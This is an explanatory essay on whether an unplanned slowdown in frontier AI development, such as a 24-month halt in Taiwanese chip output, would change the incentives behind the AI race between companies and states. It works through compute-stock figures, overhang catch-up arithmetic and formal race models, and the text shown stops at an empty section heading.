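# Whether an unplanned AI slowdown changes the incentives that drive AI racing

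## What drives AI racing, and two views of a forced break

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states gain from reaching an AI capability before their rivals. The companies involved are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American ones, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the Chinese companies that trail them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the competition itself as a source of danger, because developers and states that hurry for advantage are more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. The study surveyed 272 international experts using the Delphi method, which gathers expert judgement in repeated rounds.

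Most proposals for slowing the AI race rely on someone deciding to slow it. An unplanned slowdown is a drop in the pace of frontier AI development that no developer or government chose as a policy of restraint. It could result from a blockade that cuts off the supply of chips, or from a memory shortage. Competitors then move more slowly for a while. What they do afterwards depends on the race incentives, which are the reasons a competitor gains by going faster, given what the others do.

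### Four reasons to go faster

The most obvious incentive to race is the prize for arriving first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models racing as a contest for a commercial prize, in which arriving earlier improves a lab's position but doesn't guarantee a win. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys every lab's final stake, but a lab deciding whether to speed up has no commercial reason to count its rivals' losses. In the paper's calibration, three racing labs get through the takeoff period, when AI progress is very rapid, in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Both figures depend on modelling choices, such as how much a head start helps a lab win, and the gap between them matters more here than either number.

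A competitor that cares little about the prize can still race because it fears what a rival would do with a lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar obstacle to restraint, in which each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gave individuals a choice between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and tested whether they responded to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their place in the race. It found that falling behind drove unsafe development. An experiment on individuals is thin evidence about company boards, but if the result carries over, a shortage that sets one developer back more than the others could make that developer more reckless.

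Investors' expectations of growth are the third incentive. Frontier developers buy much of their hardware with money from investors who expect the business to grow. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, its prospectus warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Quartz reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". How much investors punish slowness is less clear. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning that a six-week training delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

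Governments also race each other. Amodei, in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, compared very powerful AI to dropping ten million polymathic Nobel laureates into a country, with effects on its economy, science, intelligence work and defence. Officials who see AI this way find it hard to let a rival country build it first. David Sacks, President Trump's "AI czar", said that neither the United States nor China could risk the other gaining a "decisive advantage" in AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, cite his remark as typical of the mood in Washington. When Amodei proposed a slower pace for safety in September 2026, the replies from both sides were about national standing. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development,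 according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

A single shock can affect these incentives differently. A memory shortage might frighten investors without shrinking the prize, and a blockade might make national rivalry far more bitter.

### The hardware, and why it can stop

Compute is the processing capacity, in chips, data centres and power, that developers use to train and run their models. The most important chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform the huge numbers of parallel calculations that AI requires. Most accelerators are leading-edge chips, made with the most advanced production process available. Each one also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data. An accelerator is useless without this memory, so a shortage of either processors or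 memory delays the finished product.

Taiwan makes almost all the leading-edge chips for AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick explain that American firms design nearly all of the most powerful GPUs and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them. TSMC has opened a plant in Arizona and has committed more than $100 billion to expanding in the United States. But in 2025, chips from Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that assembles the processor and its memory into a working unit. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

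War over Taiwan is therefore the obvious route to an unplanned slowdown, and it could start for reasons unrelated to AI. When *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* appeared, the prediction market Manifold put the chance of a Chinese invasion at around 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post called the first figure a little high and expressed doubt that the markets counted blockades and other actions short of invasion.

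### A shortage is not a pause

An agreed pause is a halt or limit that competitors or governments deliberately adopt together. It needs promises and a way to check them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a plan, published by Amodei in September 2026, that illustrates how this could work. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with employee-like access and verify that it follows its stated safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate globally.

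Unlike a treaty, a shortage involves no promises, so nobody can build a reputation for keeping them. Nobody verifies anything either, so a developer has to guess how many chips its rival had in stock. Everyone expects to resume, and the sensible way to prepare is to order hardware and sign up suppliers. The end date depends on factories and shipping, not on whether the models have become safer. A shortage does have the advantage of constraining companies that would refuse to sign a treaty, since they cannot train on chips that do not exist.

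Two intermediate cases cause confusion. In the first, a single company delays its own work, as Anthropic did when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay is deliberate, but nobody else has agreed to it. One contributor to the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that such a halt is not credible without assurances and favours the least responsible competitors. In the second, a government imposes a blockade to catch up. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think that Beijing could come to see an attack on Taiwan partly as a way of levelling the AI playing field. American developers would then face an unplanned slowdown that Beijing had caused partly to improve its own position in the race.

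### The same race, later

On the first view, a shock delays the race but doesn't change its rewards. Suppose every developer loses eighteen months. This equal delay preserves the gaps between competitors. Developers still benefit from arriving first and trust their rivals no more than before, and investors who stayed in now want the growth they missed. Competitors therefore have no new reason to choose differently.

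The restarted race could even be worse than the original. Holden Karnofsky, in *We're not ready*, warned that the end of a partial pause might bring progress "much faster than the default and with a more intense international race", partly because of overhang, the inputs that pile up unused during a halt. A one-sided delay raises a different worry. Scott Alexander, surveying the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, set out the argument that if America paused and China did not, the situation afterwards would be the same as before, except that China would have caught up.

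Similar reasoning applies to governments. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign-policy publication, advised the United States to prepare for a long competition with Beijing and to make no technological or geopolitical concessions, even after a market correction in AI. War would harden positions further. If leaders came to see AI as decisive during a war over Taiwan, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts attacks on chip plants and data centres, secret national projects and "little room for safety research, let alone any sort of coordination on AI".

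### A break that changes the competitors

The second view focuses on what can happen during the break. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote a July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. In an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026), he said that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. In 2022, Katja Grace argued in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* that slowing AI should be taken seriously. Her definition of slowing includes a general decline in funding for the field, which can happen without anyone making it a policy.

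A delay can change politics as well as research. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* describes a path on which AI spreads through the economy before superintelligence arrives, people begin to fear for their jobs, and politicians find that they can win votes by supporting restraint. A shock that added several years would give a coalition for restraint more time to form. According to the essay, that coalition would be defeated if the government came to treat AI as a matter of national survival against China, because security arguments tend to override even strong domestic concerns.

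Competitors can also change their behaviour without becoming nicer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading and a lagging state and finds that a mutual pause can become stable when the winner's advantage shrinks. It also finds that moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause rational in more cases. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has a comparable result for firms. In its "pacing profile", two equally capable firms both pause if their capabilities are not too far above the safety threshold, and race if they are further above it. The threshold is the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle without added risk. If a shortage held capabilities still while safety research continued, the same two firms might stop racing even though their payoffs had not changed.

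A break may also change which country leads. The United States and China both depend on Taiwanese chip production, so it is not obvious which would be ahead after losing it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might keep much of its advantage by relying on TSMC's Arizona plant and Intel while ending chip sales to China, but the author is openly unsure.

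Karnofsky and Kokotajlo were both writing about deliberate slowing, and parts of their arguments don't apply well to a shortage. One of Karnofsky's cases was a ban on large training runs during which hardware capacity kept growing, whereas a chip shortage stops that growth too. He also feared that people would think the advocates of a pause had cried wolf, but a blockade has no such advocates to discredit. Any slowdown provides Kokotajlo's extra time, but somebody has to use it. The contributor who doubted one-sided halts also thought a pause would be useful only insofar as people used it to build governance that reduced risk afterwards. That work is the purpose of an agreed pause, but companies in a shortage are concerned first with finding chips. The two views disagree less than they appear to, since they differ only on whether, by the time supply returns, anything has changed what a competitor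 gains by going faster or what it expects the others to do.

### Where the competitors stood in late 2026

Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, Alberto saw Anthropic and OpenAI as dominating the frontier, but Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which it says ranks first on one index of coding agents. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an average gap with China of about seven months, measured by the research group Epoch, and adds two because American companies often hold their best models back before release. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The think tank IFP estimates that this alone should give them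 a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese labs recover half of it through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A forced break that delayed one American company by half a year more than the others could change who leads. A slowdown in the United States would also leave Chinese labs with fewer new models to learn from, so the gap between the countries need not shrink by a full month for every month of delay.

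### What to check in a particular slowdown

Anyone who has to judge a given case can work through it in this order:

1. What has stopped, what carries on, and for how long? A halt in new chips leaves the existing data centres running, and some developers will have larger stocks than others.
2. Did the shock change the rewards of the race, or only its dates? An equal delay is the hardest case for anyone who expects behaviour to change.
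3. Which developers will still be at the frontier when supply returns, and how far apart?
4. Do investors keep paying for growth that has to wait, or do they revise what they think AI is worth?
5. Do governments treat the shortage as a shared accident or as proof that they must control chip production at home?
6. Has anyone used the time to reach an agreement that rivals can verify, and will it still suit them on the day the chips arrive?
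7. Has safety research gained on capabilities? Safety researchers need compute too, and a shortage may hit them first.

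## What stops, what continues and who is hit in a supply shock

Two shortages that take the same number of chips off the market can leave rivals in very different positions. To judge a shortage's effect, it helps to know which input has been cut off, what keeps advancing without it, how evenly the loss is spread among rivals, whether anyone knows when the shortage will end, and whether a rival caused it.

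TSMC has already provided a mild example of a supply shock. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* calls the company a "de facto brake" on the AI build-out because it cut its capital spending in 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT had set off a spending boom among the companies that buy AI chips. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in early 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build, so the $52–56 billion TSMC planned to spend that year would add almost no chips in 2026 and only a few in 2027. Only processors are in short supply, and everything else continues. Because all the big buyers have to wait, can hope for relief in 2028 or 2029, and have no rival to blame, the shortage slows developers without giving any of them a new reason to fear another.

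### A 24-month stop in Taiwan

A harsher shock makes a better reference case. Suppose leading-edge chip output from Taiwan stops for 24 months and then returns, while chips already installed keep running. A blockade or an earthquake could cause this. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* points out that Taiwan faces both seismic and political risks.

Factories elsewhere could not fill the gap. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that projects under way should raise American chip capacity by about 50% by 2030, but that the United States would still account for only about 10% of global output. A company that began building a factory on the first day of the stop would finish it around the time Taiwanese supply returned, or a year after that.

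The war in Iran threatened construction and funding more than chip supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an April 2026 assessment that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the compute build-out, though it could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

In the reference case, developers keep training and running models on the chips they have. They also gain capacity for a while, because chips can take additional time to install and bring online after delivery, as Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes. Builders can finish data centres and connect them to power. Nvidia can design its next accelerators, although it can't get them made, and researchers can look for better algorithms.

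How far algorithms would improve on a fixed stock of chips is uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes a pessimistic position. It forecasts the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a given success rate. Its rule is a simple proportion:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

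Under the rule, the time horizon stops growing if compute stops growing. But the paper estimates the ratio from OpenAI's record during a period when compute was growing fast, and applies it to a gradual slowdown taken from OpenAI's own spending forecasts. A complete stop is well outside those data. A more useful finding here is that the delays are longer for longer tasks, and longer at 80% reliability than at 50%. A shock would then delay the most ambitious milestones the most.

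Nobody would know at the start that the stop would last 24 months. Beijing could lift a blockade in a day and leave the factories intact, whereas a destroyed factory would take years to replace. According to Stratechery, getting a chip to work on a new manufacturing process also takes years, which is one reason so few companies leave TSMC for Intel or Samsung. A chip designer that expects a short stop will wait for TSMC, and if the stop turns out to be long, it will have lost time it needed to switch.

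### Who holds the chips when deliveries stop

Once new chips stop arriving, who can keep working at the frontier depends on the chips already installed. Analysts count this stock in H100-equivalents, which measure the computing power of different accelerators relative to one Nvidia H100. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts chips by owner, gives Chinese companies a smaller share, just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, but it excludes smuggled chips. Smuggling could account for much of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100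 chips into China by then, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise China's share by ownership to roughly 9%. None of these shares includes the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI describes such renting as generally legal under American export controls, but Washington could block it in a crisis.

American developers would also have more room to grow during a stop than Chinese ones. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the leading developers do not yet use much of the global stock, so a company like OpenAI could keep expanding for some time by outbidding other users for rented chips. Its Chinese competitors would be bidding for a much smaller pool.

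Domestic production would help China only a little. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it loses access to foreign memory. If Huawei kept its memory suppliers and maintained its 2026 output throughout the stop, in two years it would make less than 8% of what Nvidia made in 2026 alone. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch ranks as the world's largest.

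China would lose supply as well. An American rule of January 2026 allows case-by-case exports of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that it could permit up to a million of them. Actual deliveries may be lower, but a million is large beside a Chinese stock of perhaps two million H100-equivalents. The wider economy would suffer too. Epoch traced chips through input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, and found China 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That figure reflects damage to factories in general, so it is weak evidence about the effect on AI laboratories.

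The stop would therefore leave the United States with about seven times China's installed compute, and that ratio would narrow only slowly. The United States would lose the growth that might have widened it. Whether the shock is "bad for America" or "good for China" depends on whether we compare the result with the day before the stop or with what would have happened without it.

### When a rival caused it

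Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that if Beijing hopes to catch up by cutting off Taiwanese chips, its opportunity shrinks as TSMC's foreign factories become more independent. China would then have a reason to act early, while the disruption would still hurt. Stratechery argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would become destroying TSMC, which it could do with missiles and without an invasion.

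Epoch's figures make it look doubtful that China would catch up, since its factories could replace so little of the lost supply. The figures are still compatible with a more defensive motive, because a government that expects its rival's lead to become permanent might accept heavy losses just to stop that lead from growing.

There are good reasons to think Beijing would hold back. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress that politics, more than AI, will decide what China does about Taiwan, and they point to its fragile economy and doubts about its army's readiness. Beijing may also think that talk of imminent human-level AI is exaggerated. According to The Straits Times, the American intelligence community's public assessment is that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. China's own economic exposure is a further deterrent, which some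 American proposals try to strengthen. Stratechery proposes letting Chinese companies buy from both Nvidia and TSMC, so that Beijing would have more to lose from a strike. Amodei has called selling such chips to China "crazy". They disagree about whether a larger American lead makes the United States safer or makes an attack on the source of that lead more attractive.

An earthquake and a blockade could remove the same chips for the same 24 months, with the same effect on compute, but American leaders would learn about Beijing's intentions only from the blockade. They would conclude that Beijing was willing to accept enormous losses to slow American AI, or at least would find that reading hard to dismiss even if Beijing had acted over Taiwan's status alone. They would then expect another attempt and have a stronger reason to rebuild quickly and reach the next capability first.

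Chinese developers already have some experience of a shortage caused by a rival. American export controls deliberately limit their access to chips, and DeepSeek had to delay a model because it lacked compute, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick. Beijing has responded by expanding domestic chip production and restricting exports of rare earth metals and magnets, which American supply chains need. The controls are gradual and leave China with some legal imports, so China's response is a weak guide to how Washington would respond to a total cutoff. But it does suggest that the victim of a deliberate shortage tries to escape it and to retaliate.

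### Catching up when supply returns

The size of any burst of progress from overhang depends first on how far compute has fallen behind. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, doubling every six months. At that rate, OpenAI would miss four doublings during a 24-month stop and restart with a sixteenth of the compute it would otherwise have had.

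If growth resumed at the old rate, the gap would never close. The company would follow the same curve two years late. If compute instead doubled every four months, it would gain one doubling a year on the old trend and regain it 48 months after supply returned, six years after the stop began. The general formula, with *D* for the length of the stop, *a* for the old doubling time and *b* for the new one, is:

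months to catch up = *D* × *b* ÷ (*a* − *b*) = 24 × 4 ÷ (6 − 4) = 48

The calculation leaves out chips that wear out or are retired, and losing chips during the stop would widen the gap. The catch-up time also depends heavily on the new pace. It is two years with a doubling every three months and ten years with a doubling every five months.

None of this is a forecast. After those 48 months, OpenAI would have 4,096 times as much compute as on the day of the shock, and it's hard to believe the old trend would have continued that far either. The industry's compute grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new global computing capacity doubles about every nine months, which would put the shortfall from the stop nearer a factor of six. A rebound faster than the old trend would need more factories than existed before, and somebody would have to start paying for them during the stop.

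Historical evidence offers little support for a complete rebound. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviewed a database of 135 performance curves and 21 case studies of technological progress, several hundred graphs in all. It looked for cases where an outside cause interrupted a clear trend and better inputs then drove fast growth back towards it.

Only the land speed record came close. Progress stopped in 1939, when war diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Jet engines improved greatly in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. Once a jet-powered car took the record, two years of very rapid progress followed, but the record did not quite return to its old trend before stalling again. Optical cables showed a more convincing pause and recovery, but technical difficulties caused the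 pause. Alcohol was another candidate, because American industry improved during Prohibition while legal brewing and distilling stood still. However, the researcher found no usable cost data, and people drank less after the ban than before it. The researcher concluded that AI progress would more probably resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if it resumed at all.

Some of the reasons behind that conclusion do not apply to a chip shortage. The study suggests that overhang is rare because temporary bans tend to become permanent, because a ban destroys the excitement that brings in money and talent, and because a halted industry stops buying its inputs. In a shortage, there is no ban to extend and customers are desperate to buy, though excitement could still fade. The land speed record resembles a shortage more than a ban, because better engines existed but car builders could not get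 them. However, it is a hobby with little money behind it. The United States Navy is a more troubling comparison. It built few large warships under the arms treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, then more than a hundred aircraft carriers during the Second World War. Aircraft had improved in between, but the country paid for the ships because of the war.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* makes the economic case for a slow recovery. Progress needs hardware, algorithms, and supporting infrastructure such as engineering tools and experienced teams. A pause reduces demand for all of them at once, so companies invest less in each. Many of the missing steps also have to happen in order, and extra money can't speed them up much. A rebound would have to use up the overhang within months to leave less time for safety work than steady progress would have. The essay makes one exception, and the reference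 case comes very close to it. The essay's author would be much less surprised by a sharp spike after a pause that held back a single input, such as hardware production, while everything else continued at full speed.

One reader gave a much more alarming estimate. After a three-year pause, three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, would let the same budget buy 64 times as much computing power. Equally fast algorithmic progress would raise the effective gain to 4,096 times, and doubling budgets every year would raise it to about 32,000 times. Another reader argued that a pause limited to the largest training runs would preserve around 90% of the overhang, and that new companies would be drawn to invest because the leaders' advantage was shrinking. The essay's author answered that chip companies plan around expected demand, so no one should assume that every input would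 keep growing as before.

In a chip shortage, much of the hardware factor disappears. Nvidia might have better designs ready, but no factory would have been making them in quantity. A reply to the AI Impacts study suggested that AI could differ from other technologies because compute is its bottleneck and will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses. That price assumption would not hold if Taiwan stopped producing chips. Algorithms, chip designs, empty data centres with power connected, and unspent money could still pile up.

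Whether preparations pile up depends on what competitors expect. A company has little reason to finish a data centre for chips that may never come, unless it believes that the race will resume and that a rival will be ready on the first day. If enough companies believe this, their preparations create the overhang that makes the restart fast. A fast restart makes it more valuable to be near the front of the queue for chips. When compute doubles every six months, a developer whose deliveries run three months ahead of a rival's has about 41% more compute. If it doubles every four months, the same lead gives the developer about 68% more.

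## Race models in which an equal delay changes little

If a 24-month stop in chip production set every developer back by exactly 24 months, the delay would be equal. In the simplest formal models of a race, competitors make the same choices after an equal delay as they did before it. The same arithmetic explains this result in many different models.

### Why a common delay cancels out

Suppose a developer is choosing between two strategies, racing (*x*) and going carefully (*y*). Each strategy can lead to several outcomes. An outcome has a probability *q* and a value *V*, and it arrives after *T* years. If the developer discounts the future at a rate *r* per year, strategy *x* is worth:

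U(x) = sum of q × V ÷ (1 + r)^T

Now move every arrival back by *D* years:

U(x) after the delay = sum of q × V ÷ (1 + r)^(T + D) = δ × U(x), where δ = 1 ÷ (1 + r)^D

The factor δ is positive and the same for every strategy, so the delay doesn't change whether *x* beats *y*. At a discount rate of 10%, a two-year delay gives a δ of about 0.83. The value of a racing strategy falls from 100 to 83 and that of a careful one from 90 to 74, so racing is still the better choice. This holds even if rivals discount at different rates, because each compares only its own options. Any equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no competitor gains by changing only its own, is therefore still an equilibrium after the delay.

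Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the difference between its profit if it invests in research and its profit if it doesn't. An equal delay shrinks this difference without changing its sign, but only if everything in the comparison is delayed by the same amount.

During the wait, developers still have to pay salaries, interest and the rent on idle data centres. If the racing strategy needs a team that costs 15 a year to keep together and the careful one needs a team that costs 5, two years of waiting leave racing worth about 53 and caution about 64, reversing their ranking. Costs that the developer must pay whichever strategy it picks don't change the ranking.

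A delay may not change the value of outside options either. A developer that could sell its chips to a cloud company for 85 would refuse while racing was worth 100 but should accept once racing is worth 83. A chip shortage would also raise the cloud company's offer.

A delay may change the value of the prize. If it cut the value of every outcome by a third, the common factor would cancel out and racers would rank their options as before. The ranking can change if first place loses more value than second, for instance because free models have become good enough that customers won't pay extra for the best one. The argument that an equal delay changes little also assumes that the odds of disaster stay the same during the wait, which they won't if safety research advances while capabilities stand still.

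### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

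A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The maximum capability μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is close to zero, the teams take no precautions.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. Against this, the team might have won anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. That costs it ε/*n* on average. It stops trimming when the gain and the loss balance:

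s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team settles on a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is one half. The calculation doesn't include calendar time, and moving every arrival date back by two years would multiply both sides of the equation by 0.83, leaving the safety level at 0.5.

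When every team knows every capability, the result depends on the gap Δ between the top two. The strongest team wins with a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At that level, the risk the second team would have to take to overtake would outweigh the benefit of winning. If enmity is 0.6 and the gap is 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.5. A shortage that takes the same amount of capability from both teams leaves the gap and the safety level unchanged. If the leader loses 0.2 more than the runner-up, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and safety drops to 0.17. If the runner-up loses 0.2 more, safety rises to 0.83.

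An equal delay here has to mean that both teams lose the same amount of capability. If each team lost half its capability, the gap between them would also halve, and the leader's safety level would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A shortage that left rivals unsure of each other's chip stocks might therefore make them a little more careful. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

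Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the same model to study a proposal under which developers would promise to donate much of any enormous AI profits. The pledge makes the whole contest less valuable to developers, because the money goes to causes they care about less than themselves. This reduction is the same for winners and losers, so it has no effect on behaviour. The pledge also narrows the difference between winning and losing, which makes developers more careful.

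Suppose the winner donates half its prize, and the developers regard a donation as 20% as bad as a disaster. The common factor is then 0.9, which cancels out, but enmity falls to 56% of its former level. In the example above, with a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety level would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. An equal delay works like the common factor, so it would change behaviour only if it also made losing less bad compared with winning.

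Armstrong and colleagues' model has no dates, so it can't prove that dates are unimportant. They wanted a simple model, and they mention a process that unfolds over time as one possible refinement. Their result does show that strong pressure to skimp on safety can exist without any deadline, and waiting alone would not relieve that pressure.

### Patent races

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms competing for a single invention. Each firm pays a sum at the start and finishes at a random date, which is likely to be earlier the more it has paid. The race is memoryless, so a firm that has searched for five years without success is no closer to finishing than one that has just started. Stopping every firm for two years therefore only delays the race, because each firm restarts with the same chances it had when it stopped.

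When a halt delays the prize but not the costs, its effect depends on when the firms pay. If they have already paid, they have nothing new to decide, but if they must still pay today for a prize that will now come two years later, each has a reason to spend less.

Nobody can be ahead in a memoryless race, so a halt has only a temporary effect even if it is uneven. Suppose two firms each have a 50% chance of finishing in any year they work, and only one has to stop for a year. The other has a 50% chance of winning during that year. If it fails, the two are level again when the halt ends. The halt therefore raises the working firm's overall chance of winning from 50% to 75%.

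AI developers do accumulate progress, so two later models are closer to their situation. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed that even a small lead can cause a rival to give up, unless the rival has a way to jump ahead. Harris and Vickers, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. In both models, the rivals' behavior depends on the distance between them. If one firm is three steps from the finish and the other is five, a halt that stops both leaves those distances unchanged.

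These results are sensitive to the models' assumptions. Gilbert describes "seemingly endless variations" in what theory predicts about competition and research spending. The patent models are useful for identifying which features of a race a delay would have to alter, but they are a poor basis for predicting how much any company will spend.

### Rounds instead of years

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers that is played in rounds. The first to complete *W* rounds of work wins a prize *B*. In each round, a developer plays either safe, at a cost *c*, or unsafe, which costs nothing and is *v* times as fast. The two developers also share an income *b* from their existing products each round, and the faster one gets more. A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings.

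The paper then simulates a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more. A developer can always play safe, always play unsafe, or be conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying its rival's last move.

Consider a race in which the prize is far larger than the income from products along the way. Two safe developers each earn *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner, so each earns *v* times as much per round if it avoids a setback. Developers are better off all playing safe when:

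B/2W > (1 − p) × vB/2W, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/v

Safe play has to meet a harder condition to spread through the population. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one. A safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, safe play earns more when:

B/2W > (1 − p) × (vB/W + vB/2W), which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/(3v)

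If unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast, the first threshold is 0.33 and the second is 0.78. When the risk is between them, the developers would all do better by playing safe, but unsafe play takes over. The prize and the number of rounds no longer appear in either condition, because they affect each side equally. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) makes the number of rounds uncertain and states that it assumes nothing about how long the race takes.

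In this model, if a shortage stops everyone for two years between the 40th and 41st of 100 rounds, the developers play the remaining 60 rounds as they would have without it. But a shortage could also add rounds, perhaps because the planned route to more capable AI needs more chips than anyone can get and researchers have to find another.

More rounds do favour safety, because income along the way starts to matter more than the distant prize. The effect is small unless the increase is enormous. The paper's full condition gives the risk above which conditionally safe play beats unsafe play. With a prize of 10,000, product income of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1, a speed factor of 1.5 and no monitoring, it works out as follows:

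| Rounds needed | Risk above which conditionally safe play wins |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.44 |

If the risk of a setback is 0.6, a race that began at 100 rounds would have to become almost 30 times as long before conditionally safe play won, so a shock that only doubled the work would hardly matter.

Han and colleagues also argue that in very long races with a low risk of setbacks, policy should encourage risk-taking because developers would earn more that way. They measure social welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out people outside the race who might be harmed by an accident. This makes their conclusion hard to apply to frontier AI.

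One kind of slowdown in the 2020 paper does change behaviour a great deal. A safe developer can slow down a rival that has played unsafe, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, although this also slows the safe developer. If the punishment is severe enough to stop both completely, safe play beats unsafe play even in the zone where unsafe play would otherwise take over. The punishment works because only unsafe play triggers it, whereas a chip shortage slows developers however they play and so gives them no reason to change.

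### What people did when they fell behind

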